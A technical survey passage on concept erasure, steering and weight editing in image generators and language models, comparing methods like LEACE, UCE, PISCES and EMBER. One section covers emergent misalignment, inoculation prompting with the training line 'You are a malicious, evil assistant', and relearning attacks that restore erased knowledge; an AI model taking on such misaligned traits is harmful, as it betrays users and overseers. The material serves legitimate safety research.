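*RASteer* (2026), a method for image generators, adjusts the unwanted concept's direction before deleting it. It projects out the part that lies along concepts to keep, with a strength that depends on the measured overlap. In the running example, projecting out this part fully turns z's direction into (0.8, −0.6). Deleting that direction leaves (0.6, 0.8) unchanged, so steering along y commutes with the deletion. But the deletion only shrinks the covariance with z from (1, 0) to (0.36, 0.48), which has length 0.6. SPLINCE can remove this covariance completely and still leave (0.6, 0.8) unchanged because its projection is oblique.

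The order matters when v is the direction of the erased concept. Steering first has no effect, because the eraser deletes the whole shift. To give every activation the same chosen level of the concept, we erase first and then steer, as in the affine concept editing of Marshall and colleagues.

### Leakage after a shift

Adding the same αv to every erased activation leaves the covariance with z at zero, whatever the direction of v. The shift therefore doesn't help a linear probe predict z. It doesn't help a newly trained nonlinear probe either, since the probe can subtract the constant. *LEACE* proves that every constant term satisfies the erasure condition, and that the one that keeps the average activation fixed gives the smallest edit. Adding αv to that edit increases the expected squared change by exactly α²‖v‖², from 1 to 5 in the running example.

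A constant shift can change how later layers, which were trained on the original activations, process nonlinear traces of z. Suppose one coordinate x of the erased activation is 0 for every input without the concept, and −1 or +1 equally often for inputs with it. A neuron in the next layer outputs x − 1 when that is positive and 0 otherwise. Without steering, the neuron always outputs 0. If we add 1 to x, the output stays at 0 for inputs without the concept but averages 0.5 for inputs with it, so a linear probe on the next layer can now detect z.

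Steering shifts can also be very large. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) compares mean steering vectors with the natural change in activation when a model switches tasks. In one setting with a Qwen model and one with a Llama model, the steering vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the median natural change, and they achieved 54% and 82% of the effect of replacing the activations in all remaining layers. Steering vectors of natural length had almost no effect. So steering can produce the right output without recreating the activation the model would normally use. An eraser at a later layer may therefore receive activations quite unlike those used to fit it.

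A shift that applies to only some inputs can bring leakage back at the same layer. Let s be 1 for inputs that we steer and 0 for the rest. Then

Cov(Px + αsv, z) = α Cov(s, z) v.

If we steer 80% of the inputs with the concept and 20% of those without it, the two groups' averages differ by 0.6αv, or (0.72, 0.96) in the running example. When the groups are equally large, anyone who can tell which activations we steered can guess z with 80% accuracy. This could happen with a gate such as MAT-Steer's if it opens more often for one group than the other.

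Running the same eraser again after steering does not solve the problem. LEACE would reduce the difference to (0, 0.96), and SPLINCE would leave all of it, because it preserves v. Erasing after steering requires a new eraser fitted on the steered activations. Another option is to make the steering strength a linear function of the erased activation, since any such function has zero covariance with z. A threshold or sigmoid gate does not guarantee zero covariance.

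### Erasing two concepts

As the first section showed, perpendicular erasers fitted on the original activations can fail when we run them in sequence. If we erase z and then y in the running example, the activations still have a covariance with y of length 0.48. They have none with z, because no linear map can turn a zero covariance into a nonzero one. So in any sequence of linear erasers fitted on the original activations, the first always succeeds, but later ones may not.

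The same problem affects an eraser that runs after any other linear edit. If we reflect y, which reverses its sign, and then erase z with diag(0, 1), the remaining covariance with z is (0, −0.96), almost as long as the original. If we erase z first, no covariance with z remains.

Refitting solves this. After erasing z, we compute the new covariance with y and fit y's eraser to that. The running example has only two dimensions, so the two edits leave nothing, but in a real model they remove two dimensions out of thousands. If both erasers are LEACE, their order no longer matters, because in whitened coordinates the two edits together delete the plane that contains both covariance vectors.

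We can also erase both concepts in one step, because the label in *LEACE* can be a vector. With the label (z, y), the cross-covariance is a matrix with two columns, and LEACE deletes the plane they span. This gives the same result as refitting.

Erasing z and y jointly does not erase their combination. Suppose male nurses and female doctors have activation +1, female nurses and male doctors have activation −1, and all four groups are equally large. Men and women both average 0, as do nurses and doctors, so neither label covaries with the activation. But the activation perfectly separates the two pairs of groups. To remove this information too, we would treat the four groups as four classes, and LEACE would then delete up to three dimensions.

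Developers of image generators often want to erase many concepts at once, such as a list of copyrighted characters. *CASteer* (2025) describes two ways to do this. One is to average the concepts' steering vectors and remove the average. The paper uses this method for harmful content, averaging seven concepts that include hate, violence and self-harm. Removing the average deletes only one direction, so it usually leaves part of each concept. In the running example, removing the average of the directions for z and y leaves a covariance of length 0.45 with each.

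The other way is to make the vectors perpendicular to each other and then remove them all, which takes a single matrix multiplication. Subtracting each concept's component without this step would remove any shared part twice. For example, if two concept vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.95, an activation of length 1 along the first would end up at −0.95 along the second. On the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4, CASteer with perpendicular vectors erased "Snoopy" together with either "Mickey" or "nudity" about as well as it erased each concept alone.

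*Precise, Fast, and Low-cost Concept Erasure in Value Space* (2024) tested erasing sets of 1, 15, 25 and 40 concepts. Its method edits the vectors that carry the prompt's content into the image, keeping only the part perpendicular to all the target concepts. It erased the targets well at every set size. Another method, SLD, puts all the unwanted concepts into a single prompt. It became less precise as the list grew, possibly because the text encoder cuts off long prompts.

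Many of these methods use a gate to change only activations that resemble the target. CASteer, for example, subtracts a concept's component only where it is positive. If the component is +1 for inputs with the concept and −1 for inputs without it, this moves the first group to 0 and leaves the second at −1. The generator may stop drawing the concept, but a linear probe can still detect it.

Gates also make order matter again, because one removal can change whether the next gate opens. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) avoids this by computing every gate and every removal from the same unedited vector, then subtracting the sum of the removals. It too suggests making the directions perpendicular first, so that closely related concepts overlap less.

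### Edits at successive layers

A model always runs its layers in the same order, so the order of edits at different layers is fixed, but we still have to choose how to fit them. Concept scrubbing, described above, fits each layer's eraser with the erasers at all earlier layers already running. A small example shows why.

Suppose half the inputs have the concept. The first coordinate, x₁, is 1 for inputs with the concept and 0 for the others. The second coordinate, x₂, is −1 or +1 equally often for inputs with the concept and 0 for the others. A neuron in the next layer outputs x₂ − x₁ when that is positive and 0 otherwise. In the unedited model this neuron always outputs 0, so an eraser fitted to that model's activations in the next layer does not need to change it.

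LEACE at the first layer sets x₁ to its average, 0.5, for every input. The neuron now outputs 0.5 for half the inputs with the concept and still outputs 0 for all the others, so the first edit has created a linear trace of z. An eraser fitted on the unedited model would not remove this trace, but one fitted with the first edit active would.

The same applies when we steer at one layer and erase at a later one. We should fit the eraser with steering on, at the strength we plan to use. If users can change the strength, the covariance with z may change too, and a single eraser would have to remove that covariance at every strength they can choose.

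Fitting in sequence takes more storage or computation. The experiments in *LEACE* stored the activations of every example at each layer before moving to the next, which took up to 500 GB. Recomputing them instead saves the space, but the total computation then grows with the square of the number of layers.

Fitting the layers in sequence also sets each layer's edit without accounting for the later ones. *LinEAS* (2025), a steering method, notes that fitting in sequence only partly resolves the inconsistencies that come from fitting each layer separately. LinEAS trains the edits at all layers together, so it can trade off a change at one layer against a change at another. It can also use a penalty to limit how many activations it edits.

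### Intervention algebras

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) gives general rules for when order matters. It starts with edits that set a variable to a fixed value, whatever its value was before. The order of two such edits doesn't matter if they set different variables, but if they set the same variable, only the later edit has an effect. Any set of edits with the same structure is an intervention algebra. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes such edits as modular, because we can make one without disturbing the results of the others.

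We can use these rules to simplify any sequence of edits by dropping each edit that a later one overwrites, then putting the rest in a standard order. Geiger and colleagues prove that two sequences are equivalent exactly when they simplify to the same list. For example, setting the tone to formal, the language to German and then the tone to casual has the same effect as setting the language to German and the tone to casual.

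An edit that depends on the old value can break the rule that the last edit alone determines the result. Geiger and colleagues give the example of an edit that changes 0 to 1 and 1 to 0, which restores the original value when applied twice. The edits in earlier sections also differ in whether they depend on the old value.

| Edit | Result of applying it twice |
|---|---|
| Erasure with a projection | The same as applying it once |
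| Resetting a concept to a chosen level | The level chosen last |
| Adding a steering vector | The sum of the two shifts |
| Reflection | The original activation |

A variable in this theory does not have to be a single coordinate. For example, changing the tens digit of 352 to 7 gives 372, and the result depends on the old number, but edits to digits follow both rules if we treat each digit as a variable. Geiger and colleagues similarly treat perpendicular directions in an activation as separate variables. The directions do not have to be perpendicular, because their theory allows any reversible change of coordinates.

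To explain the results at the start of this section, we can write any activation in the running example as a(1, 0) + b(0.6, 0.8), with a = x₁ − 0.75x₂ and b = 1.25x₂. Steering along y changes only b. SPLINCE sets a to 0 and leaves b alone, so the two edits act on different variables and commute. LEACE also leaves b alone, but it sets a to −0.6b. Steering first changes b, so LEACE then sets a to a different value and the result changes.

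The same coordinates give another way to erase two concepts. The SPLINCE eraser for y that preserves z sets b to 0, and its matrix is [[1, −0.75], [0, 0]]. We can fit this eraser and the one for z on the original activations, then apply either one alone or both in either order. Applying both gives the same result as joint LEACE, without refitting either eraser.

The method extends to more concepts if each eraser preserves all the other concepts. But we then need labels for every concept before fitting any eraser, and if we add a concept later, we have to refit them all. The edits also get larger as the directions get closer together.

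Geiger and colleagues caution that a steering edit can succeed without showing how a network reasons. Steering can push activations outside the range that inputs produce, and can even act on a part of the network that has the same value for every input. We may therefore find coordinates in which our edits commute without finding the variables the model uses.

Researchers usually guess those variables and then test the guess. Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, try to learn them from data instead, which would help with tasks that people do not know how to break into steps, such as protein folding. Their method assumes that a few hidden factors explain the effects that many low-level variables have on each other. It can identify those factors only if each has some low-level variables linked to it alone. They tested the method on simulations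 and on a network that does arithmetic, which is still far from finding the concepts in a language model.

### One target for several edits

We can describe the final state we want and train a single edit to reach it, instead of choosing an order for separate edits. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* by Mathieu Pont and Christoph Garth (October 2026) does this with topological concept representations (TCR).

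TCR gives each concept a score, which is the loss of the best constant guess minus the loss of the best probe. A score of zero means that the probe finds nothing. TCR then measures how much erasing concept i with LEACE lowers the score of concept j:

interference of i with j = 1 − (score of j after erasing i) / (score of j before).

In the running example, with squared error as the loss, z and y both have a score of 1. Erasing z lowers y's score to 0.64, so the interference is 0.36. TCR trains a new probe after the erasure, so by this measure SPLINCE would do no better than LEACE.

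Pont and Garth adapted this measure from Naowarat and colleagues, who used the error rate on one concept after erasing another. TCR averages the interference in the two directions, so it can hide a large difference between them.

The scores define a landscape in which each concept is a peak whose height is its score, and a pass connects each pair of peaks. The height of the pass is the average interference multiplied by the lower of the two scores. If the landscape starts under water and the water level falls, the peaks appear as separate islands, and two islands join when the water reaches the pass between them. TCR records the height of each peak and the level at which its island joins one with a higher peak. For n concepts this gives n − 1 joining levels, far fewer than the number of pairs.

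To edit the activations, we specify a target landscape. Lowering a peak to zero erases a concept, keeping a peak at its height preserves one, and lowering a pass separates two concepts. A single target can combine all three. TCR then trains a transformation of the activations, remeasuring the landscape at each step, until it is close to the target.

Pont and Garth tested TCR mainly as preparation for erasure. A small neural network first reduced the interference between the task and the unwanted concept, and then one of seven existing methods erased the concept. They measured worst-group accuracy, the task accuracy for the combination of task label and concept label where it is lowest. In one data set, Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the unwanted concept is the background. In the training data, 95% of the birds appear on the matching background, but in the test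 data each type of bird appears equally often on land and water.

TCR raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 21.89 points across the seven methods and four data sets. Every method had to keep a linear probe's balanced accuracy on the concept below 55%. The table shows the results with LEACE. Nonlinear leakage is scored from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect prediction).

| Data set | Worst group: no edit | Worst group: LEACE | Worst group: TCR, then LEACE | Nonlinear leakage: no edit | Nonlinear leakage: TCR, then LEACE |
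|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 56.5 | 13.7 | 74.5 | 79.8 | 78.6 |
| Biographies of surgeons and nurses | 78.8 | 59.5 | 81.6 | 98.9 | 98.6 |
| Tweets, by dialect | 39.2 | 50.5 | 58.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 |
| Online comments, by mention of gender | 53.3 | 52.6 | 60.6 | 42.8 | 37.8 |

The average gain depends heavily on the gains on Waterbirds (53.9 points) and the biographies (21.3 points). The gain on the other two data sets was about 6 points. On the online comments, using TCR to prepare the activations for LEACE also lowered overall accuracy from 67.6% to 65.0%.

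A nonlinear probe could still find the concept almost as easily as before any edit. Pont and Garth therefore describe the gains as better task preservation at the same linear leakage, and do not claim to remove the concept completely. On the biographies, even a linear probe could predict gender almost perfectly among the surgeons alone and among the nurses alone.

These tests provide little evidence about combining many edits. Each involved one task and one unwanted concept, so the landscape had only two peaks and one pass, and its topology added no information beyond the three numbers. The network also learned from task labels, which may explain some of the gain.

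Pont and Garth used up to 20 concepts in a different experiment, in which they trained a small image classifier to match the landscape of a larger one. With one type of small classifier, their method reached 73.7% accuracy, compared with 73.4% for the best existing method, and the larger model's concepts were easier to recover. With another type, an existing method did better on both measures.

Measuring interference also takes many tests when there are many concepts. Twenty concepts have 380 ordered pairs, and each pair needs its own test of how well one concept is preserved when the other is erased. Pont and Garth therefore used a quicker measure in the experiment with 20 concepts, the squared cosine between two concepts' covariance vectors after whitening. In the running example this is 0.6² = 0.36, the same as the measured interference.

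## Writing concept edits into the weights

The edits described so far change activations while the model runs. Anyone with a copy of the model can undo such an edit by deleting the code that applies it. In *PEAK*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore consider run-time erasure ineffective for openly released image generators. A permanent edit changes the weights, so every copy of the edited model includes it.

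### Folding an edit into a matrix

Many parts of a network read an activation x through a weight matrix W and a constant term b, giving Wx + b. If we apply an affine edit Px + d just before this step, the result is

W(Px + d) + b = (WP)x + (Wd + b).

We can therefore replace W with WP and b with Wd + b, and get exactly the same output with no extra computation. In the running example, a row of W with weights (3, 2) becomes (0, 2) if we fold in the LEACE eraser for z, and (0, 4.25) if we fold in SPLINCE. Edits with gates or gradients are not affine, so this method does not work for them.

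Editing the residual stream is harder because many matrices read it and it also passes directly to later layers. To delete a direction from the stream everywhere, we multiply everything that writes to the stream, including the token embeddings, by the projection P. This works because the stream is the sum of what these parts write, and projecting each part gives the same result as projecting the sum. But this applies the same P at every layer, while concept scrubbing fits a separate eraser for each layer. Adding a steering vector is simpler because we only add αv to the bias of one layer's output. Many recent models have no biases, so we would need to create one.

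A folded edit applies to every input at a fixed strength. Folding can also reverse the order in which two edits act. Suppose we fold z's eraser into W and later fold in y's. The matrix becomes WP_zP_y, and because the rightmost factor acts first, the activation goes through y's eraser before z's. With the perpendicular erasers from the first section, this leaves a covariance with z of (0, −0.48). Matrices that write to the stream keep the original order, because each new edit multiplies them from the left.

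### Unified concept editing

An image generator such as Stable Diffusion turns each token of a prompt into a vector. Its cross-attention layers apply two matrices to these vectors. The key matrix helps determine which parts of the image a token affects, and the value matrix determines what the token contributes. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (2023) introduced UCE, which rewrites these matrices.

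Let t be the vector for a concept to erase, s the vector for its substitute (such as "person" for a celebrity's name), and p the vector for a concept to preserve. If W₀ is the original matrix, UCE finds the W that minimizes

Σ‖Wt − W₀s‖² + Σ‖Wp − W₀p‖² + λ‖W − W₀‖².

The first sum makes the generator treat each target as its substitute, and the second keeps the outputs for the listed concepts close to the originals. The last term discourages change in every direction. *Empty SPACE* (2026) notes that it also guarantees that the solution exists, which is

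W = (Σ W₀stᵀ + Σ W₀ppᵀ + λW₀)(Σ ttᵀ + Σ ppᵀ + λI)⁻¹.

An earlier method, TIME, had only the first and last terms. UCE added the list of concepts to preserve, so we can edit several concepts with less interference.

UCE can still change preserved concepts, because it minimizes the total error without requiring any single term to be zero. In *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compare this to a regression line, which need not pass through every point.

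Similarity between a target and a preserved concept is not enough to cause this damage. If λ is zero and none of the listed vectors is a combination of the others, some matrix meets every request exactly. But with λ above zero, the requests compete. Suppose there is one target and one preserved concept, both with length one, and their cosine is ρ. UCE then adds a fraction

λρ / ((1 + λ)² − ρ²)

of the target's intended shift to the preserved concept's output. With λ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.8, the target moves 81% of the way to its substitute and the preserved concept moves by 14% of the same shift. With ρ = 0.95, these figures are 64% and 31%, so UCE erases less and damages more.

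### Double projections

Zhang and colleagues make preservation an exact condition. The change Δ = W − W₀ must send every preserved vector to zero, so it can only respond to the part of t that lies outside the span of the preserved vectors. If t⊥ is that part, the smallest change that still sends the target to its substitute is

Δ = W₀(s − t) t⊥ᵀ / ‖t⊥‖².

The method gets its name from using a second projection to choose the substitute. The substitute is the point closest to t in the span of several safe concepts, rather than one fixed word, which keeps s − t small.

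As with SPLINCE, the edit grows as the target gets closer to a preserved concept, and a larger edit can damage concepts not on the list more. With a long list, t may lie almost entirely in the span of the preserved vectors. Zhang and colleagues suggest preserving only the strongest directions of that span, which makes preservation approximate again.

They erased ten kinds of object, one at a time, and checked whether an image classifier still recognized them. The table shows average recognition rates.

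| Generator and objects | No edit | UCE | Double projections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4: erased object | 85.9% | 7.8% | 0.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4: other nine | 85.9% | 79.2% | 83.5% |
| FLUX: erased object | 90.6% | 23.9% | 1.0% |
| FLUX: other nine | 90.6% | 88.4% | 90.0% |

UCE's results varied widely with the object erased. In Stable Diffusion, erasing chain saws lowered recognition of the other objects by 0.6 points, while erasing cassette players lowered it by 20.8 points.

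Double projections did not preserve the other objects perfectly either. The guarantee covers only the listed vectors, but in a real prompt the text encoder adds position information to each token and mixes the tokens. When Zhang and colleagues edited the token embeddings in FLUX before these steps, the other objects changed less.

### Erasing a hundred concepts in sequence

Requests to remove concepts often arrive over time. In *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4, applying each edit to the model produced by the previous one.

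An edit for one concept has the form Δ = abᵀ, where b determines how strongly a prompt triggers the edit and a is the direction in which the output moves. Small unintended shifts can add up. If 100 edits each move an unrelated prompt's output by 0.1, the total shift is 1 when their directions are perpendicular to one another and 10 when they are all the same.

Every edit replaced a celebrity with the same substitute, "person", so prompts that resemble it could trigger many of the edits at once. Wu, Lu and colleagues propose CEASE, which builds on SPEED, another formula-based method. CEASE requires every new edit to leave the substitute's output unchanged. When it detects interference, it also removes the earlier edits' main output directions from the new one. The table shows how often a vision-language model named the celebrities correctly, and how well images for unrelated prompts matched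 those prompts.

| Method | Erased celebrities | Other celebrities | Match on unrelated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 88.0% | 70.6% | 26.5 |
| UCE | 0.0% | 0.0% | 13.2 |
| SPEED | 0.3% | 54.4% | 22.1 |
| CEASE | 3.5% | 65.9% | 26.2 |

After 100 edits with UCE, the generator produced almost nothing but noise. Most of the improvement from SPEED to CEASE came from protecting the substitute, which alone raised recognition of the other celebrities to 65.2%.

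This is a harsh test of UCE, which can solve for a whole list of targets together. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) describes an extension of UCE called MACE, which trains a small adapter for each concept, fuses the adapters with a formula, and can erase up to 100 concepts at once. A developer who has kept the original weights could also solve again for the full list whenever a new request arrives, which avoids editing an already edited model. But solving jointly does not make the concepts independent. According to *HOSE* (2026), which proposes another projection method, related targets are likely to share directions and interact when erased together.

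### Removing a concept's features from a language model

The matrices that UCE edits receive one vector per token, so it is easy to say which input to redirect. A language model's knowledge of a subject such as Harry Potter is spread over many layers and tokens. Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, find the relevant weights with sparse autoencoders. Their method, PISCES, edits the MLP layers, the parts of a transformer that process each token separately. The output of an MLP layer is

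a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ,

where aᵢ is the activation of neuron i and vᵢ is a fixed vector stored in the weights.

PISCES first looks for autoencoder features whose decoder vectors raise or lower the probability of words related to the concept, and a person checks the selection. An autoencoder trained on the layer's outputs can also encode the vectors vᵢ, since the outputs are sums of them. PISCES selects each vᵢ that strongly contains one of the chosen features, sets that feature to a negative value, and converts the result back into a weight vector. It leaves the other vectors unchanged because each conversion introduces a small error. Each edited vector affects the layer's output only when its neuron is active.

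Gur-Arieh and colleagues erased 11 concepts from two models, then asked the edited models open-ended questions about each concept and about similar subjects, such as *The Lord of the Rings* after erasing Harry Potter. To test whether the knowledge was gone, they fine-tuned the edited model on text about the concept, leaving out any passage that answered a test question. They compared PISCES with MEMIT, which edits individual facts, and with two unlearning methods. ELM trains an adapter to change the model's predictions, and RMU fine-tunes the model to disrupt its activations on the unwanted subject. All scores are percentages of the unedited model's score.

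| Model and method | Erased concept | Similar subjects | General knowledge | Erased concept after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B: MEMIT | 16.1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 52.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B: ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 89.3 | 85.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B: RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 79.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B: PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 | 51.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B: MEMIT | 24.5 | 58.7 | 92.8 | 100.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B: ELM | 21.2 | 71.1 | 98.2 | 103.1 |
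| Llama-3.1-8B: RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 93.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B: PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 | 65.4 |

On Llama, PISCES and RMU were almost equal until the relearning test, in which RMU lost nearly all of its effect and PISCES lost much of its own. On Gemma, MEMIT resisted relearning as well as PISCES did, but it did far more damage to other knowledge.

PISCES can only erase what the autoencoder has learned to represent. It worked best for concepts with clear features, such as golf and baseball, and less well for uranium. Erasing concepts that needed many features also tended to damage more of the model's general knowledge, probably because the conversion errors added up.

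Jiang and colleagues instead use features as a target for fine-tuning an image generator. Their training pushes the features of the unwanted concept towards zero and keeps all the others at their original values. On prompts that tend to produce nudity, an automatic detector found 582 exposed body parts before the edit and 6 after, compared with 138 after UCE. The average success rate of three attacks designed to recover the erased concept fell from 96.5% to 5.6%.

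### Adding the embedding layer

Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) suspected in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* that erased knowledge returns so easily because most methods edit only the MLP layers. Token embeddings, the vectors the model starts with, also contain knowledge. The embedding of "Hogwarts" is already strongly associated with Harry Potter before any layer has processed it.

Their method, EMBER, writes each embedding e as a weighted sum of shared directions zᵢ plus an error:

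e = y₁z₁ + y₂z₂ + … + error.

Each direction can have a nonzero weight for only 1% of the tokens, which makes it more likely to represent something specific. EMBER selects directions used mostly by tokens from text about the concept, and a language model checks that these directions match the concept. EMBER then subtracts their contribution, multiplied by a strength δ, from the embeddings of the tokens found only in that text.

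EMBER can run alone or with an MLP edit. The table shows its effect on RMU and on CRISP, which fine-tunes a model to suppress autoencoder features. The figures are average accuracies over 18 concepts on multiple-choice questions, where guessing gives 25%.

| Model and method | Erased concept | After relearning | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B: no edit | 73.3 | – | 89.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B: RMU | 43.4 | 56 | 72.4 |
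| Gemma-2-2B: RMU and EMBER | 29.9 | 47 | 80.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B: CRISP | 32.9 | 55 | 70.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B: CRISP and EMBER | 29.2 | 42 | 82.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B: no edit | 84.4 | – | 92.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B: RMU | 22.8 | 70 | 78.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B: RMU and EMBER | 22.2 | 47 | 81.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B: CRISP | 36.9 | 76 | 76.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B: CRISP and EMBER | 26.9 | 52 | 79.2 |

This is one of the clearer cases of two edits that help each other. Adding EMBER improved erasure and reduced the damage to similar subjects, probably because the MLP edit no longer had to be as strong. Suslik and colleagues got the best result after relearning on Llama (35%) by combining EMBER with an MLP edit that also uses matrix factorization. Adding noise of the same size to the same embeddings had much less effect than EMBER, so the direction of the edit matters.

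The benefit depends on the question format. On open-ended questions, adding EMBER to CRISP on Gemma raised accuracy on the erased concept from 2.1% to 10.1%. Suslik and colleagues left PISCES out of their main comparison because it did poorly on multiple-choice questions. A model edited with PISCES may therefore fail to produce an answer that it can still pick from a list.

The side effects occurred mostly with words closely tied to the erased concept. After an edit erased Harry Potter, Gemma could still talk about Prince Harry. After an edit erased Valentine's Day, Llama could still describe the scent of a rose normally, but it got stuck repeating itself when asked for a romantic film.

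### Edits made during training

An edit can also be active only during fine-tuning, to control what the model learns. This could help with emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly in general.

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, projects directions for unwanted concepts out of the activations throughout fine-tuning. Developers remove the projection before they use the model. Preventative steering, which comes from work by Chen and colleagues in the same year, instead adds the unwanted trait during fine-tuning with a persona vector, a mean-difference vector for a character trait. If the vector already supplies the trait, fitting the data does not require the weights to shift towards it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the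 examples for a persona vector can be generated automatically from a description of the trait in ordinary language.

A simple model shows how preventative steering and concept ablation work. Let w be the amount of the trait that the weights produce, starting at 0, and suppose the training loss is (w − 1)². Ordinary fine-tuning ends at w = 1. Preventative steering with strength α changes the loss to (w + α − 1)², which is smallest at w = 1 − α. With α = 1 the weights learn none of the trait, and with α = 0.5 they learn half. Under concept ablation, the loss does not depend on w, so training leaves w at 0.

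Ablation does not require choosing a strength, but it also prevents the model from using the concept for the task, which may require it. Both methods may fail if the model can fit the data through another direction, and we have seen that models often represent a concept in several directions.

Overlap can also cause problems when we try to prevent several traits at once. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that persona vectors can be combined algebraically. But if two vectors have a cosine of 0.46, like those for casual and empathetic tones in an earlier section, adding both with strength 1 supplies 1.46 of each trait. In the simple model, the weights would learn −0.46 of each, and the finished model would have less of both than before fine-tuning.

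*BLOCK-EM* (2026) blocks autoencoder features during fine-tuning. To choose them, it compares a normal model with a misaligned one on 44 prompts and finds the features that change most. It then steers with each candidate and keeps those that can both induce the misalignment and repair it.

Developers can also supply the trait with a prompt. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) added the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples and found much less emergent misalignment when the sentence was absent after training. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) later found that a model trained this way can show the trait more strongly than an untreated model when the same prompt appears again. Preventative steering relies on a similar idea, so it would be worth checking whether adding the persona vector back after training has the same effect.

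### When weight edits meet other interventions

A released model may go through several changes to its weights, such as corrections to facts, removal of dangerous knowledge and compression. The first section described how Kolbeinsson and colleagues measure whether such changes compose. Their paper covers 417 combinations, but their summary on the website of the research group EleutherAI gives the number as 310.

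Their results for editing and unlearning show how large the effect of order can be. They edited facts with ordinary fine-tuning, MEMIT or LoRA (a small trained adapter). They removed knowledge useful for biological and cyber attacks with RMU or one of two simpler methods, gradient ascent and gradient difference. Gradient ascent trains the model to predict the unwanted text badly, and gradient difference also trains it to keep its predictions on other text. The table shows the success of the factual edits, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the better order and then in the worse one.

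| Unlearning method | Fine-tuning | MEMIT | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.07, 0.00 | 0.48, 0.00 | 1.00, 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | 0.99, 0.32 | 0.93, 0.53 | 1.00, 0.44 |
| RMU | 1.00, 0.99 | 0.97, 0.96 | 1.00, 1.00 |

With gradient ascent and LoRA, the edits succeeded completely in one order and failed completely in the other, as we would expect if the second change overwrote the first. With RMU, the order hardly mattered. Kolbeinsson and colleagues suggest that editing may leave unlearning intact partly because the edited facts had little to do with the dangerous knowledge. The results may therefore be worse when the two concepts are related.

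Compression made both editing and unlearning harder. For example, removing some weights before applying RMU could make the unlearning much weaker, so it is generally better to unlearn first. When Kolbeinsson and colleagues combined MEMIT with the compression method Wanda, the order in which they applied the two changed edit success by 0.24 but did not change the score on a general knowledge test.

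### Adding task vectors

A task vector is the change in a model's weights from fine-tuning on a task. Adding two task vectors to the original weights often gives a model that can do both tasks. Adding task vectors is the weight-space counterpart of summing steering vectors.

Zhu, Li and Cai (2026), in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, measured how far such sums depart from simple addition. If ℓ₀, ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the scores that the original model and the two fine-tuned models give each possible next token, perfect addition would give the merged model the scores

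ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ − ℓ₀.

They compared the merged model's actual predictions with these, and divided the discrepancy by how far the merged model had moved from the original.

The discrepancy depended on both the pair of tasks and the prompt. In a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, it was about six percentage points larger for code and safety than for code and maths when the prompts were about code, but almost the same for both pairs on maths prompts. The gap between the pairs also depended on the prompt format. On a set of public code prompts it was 6.9 points, but it fell to 0.3 when Zhu and colleagues put the same prompts into the instruction format used in fine-tuning. In a chat format that the models had not been trained on, it was 12.5 points. A developer who tests a merged model only in its training format could therefore miss the interaction.

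They could predict rough patterns of interference. Before training models for summarization and translation, they predicted which pairings of these tasks would interfere more, and all eight predictions were correct.

This kind of interference may not explain why merged models fail. Zhu (2026), in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, computed the part of each activation that came from the interaction between two task vectors and erased all of it while the merged model ran. When merging had badly damaged the model, this repaired none of the damage, which came from the shifts that each task vector caused separately. Measures of how far the activations had moved ranked the merging methods correctly, but the interaction measure did not.

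Some other definitions of interference would miss this kind of damage too. *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) measures interference as disagreement between task vectors. If two task vectors both raise a weight by 1, their disagreement is zero, but their sum raises the weight by 2, which may be too much. *Model Merging* (2026) notes that the field has no established formal definition of interference. *I-CARE* (Benitez Pereira, Escudero and Herranz Arribas, 2026) defines interference in image generators by its result, as unintended damage to related concepts that the model should have kept.

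Which method looks better after erasing 100 celebrities depends on the measure. UCE's edits changed the value matrix's outputs for unrelated prompts slightly less than CEASE's did, but UCE's images were far worse.

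## How the rest of the network responds, and how edits are tested

If we erase a concept at one layer, we know what a probe can find there but not what the model will do, because later layers still process the edited activations. Those layers may recompute the concept from other tokens, compensate for what the edit removed, or receive activations unlike any seen in training.

We therefore need to distinguish three claims. A concept is readable if a probe can predict it from the activations. It is erased if no probe of a stated kind can still predict it. It is unused if changing it would leave the model's output the same. A concept can be readable but unused, and a model can keep using a concept after we erase it at one layer.

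### Readable but not used

Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, tested whether a direction that is good for reading a concept is also good for changing it, using six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points in training. By step 1,000 of 143,000, a linear probe could read the target variable almost perfectly in every model, with an AUROC of at least 0.99.

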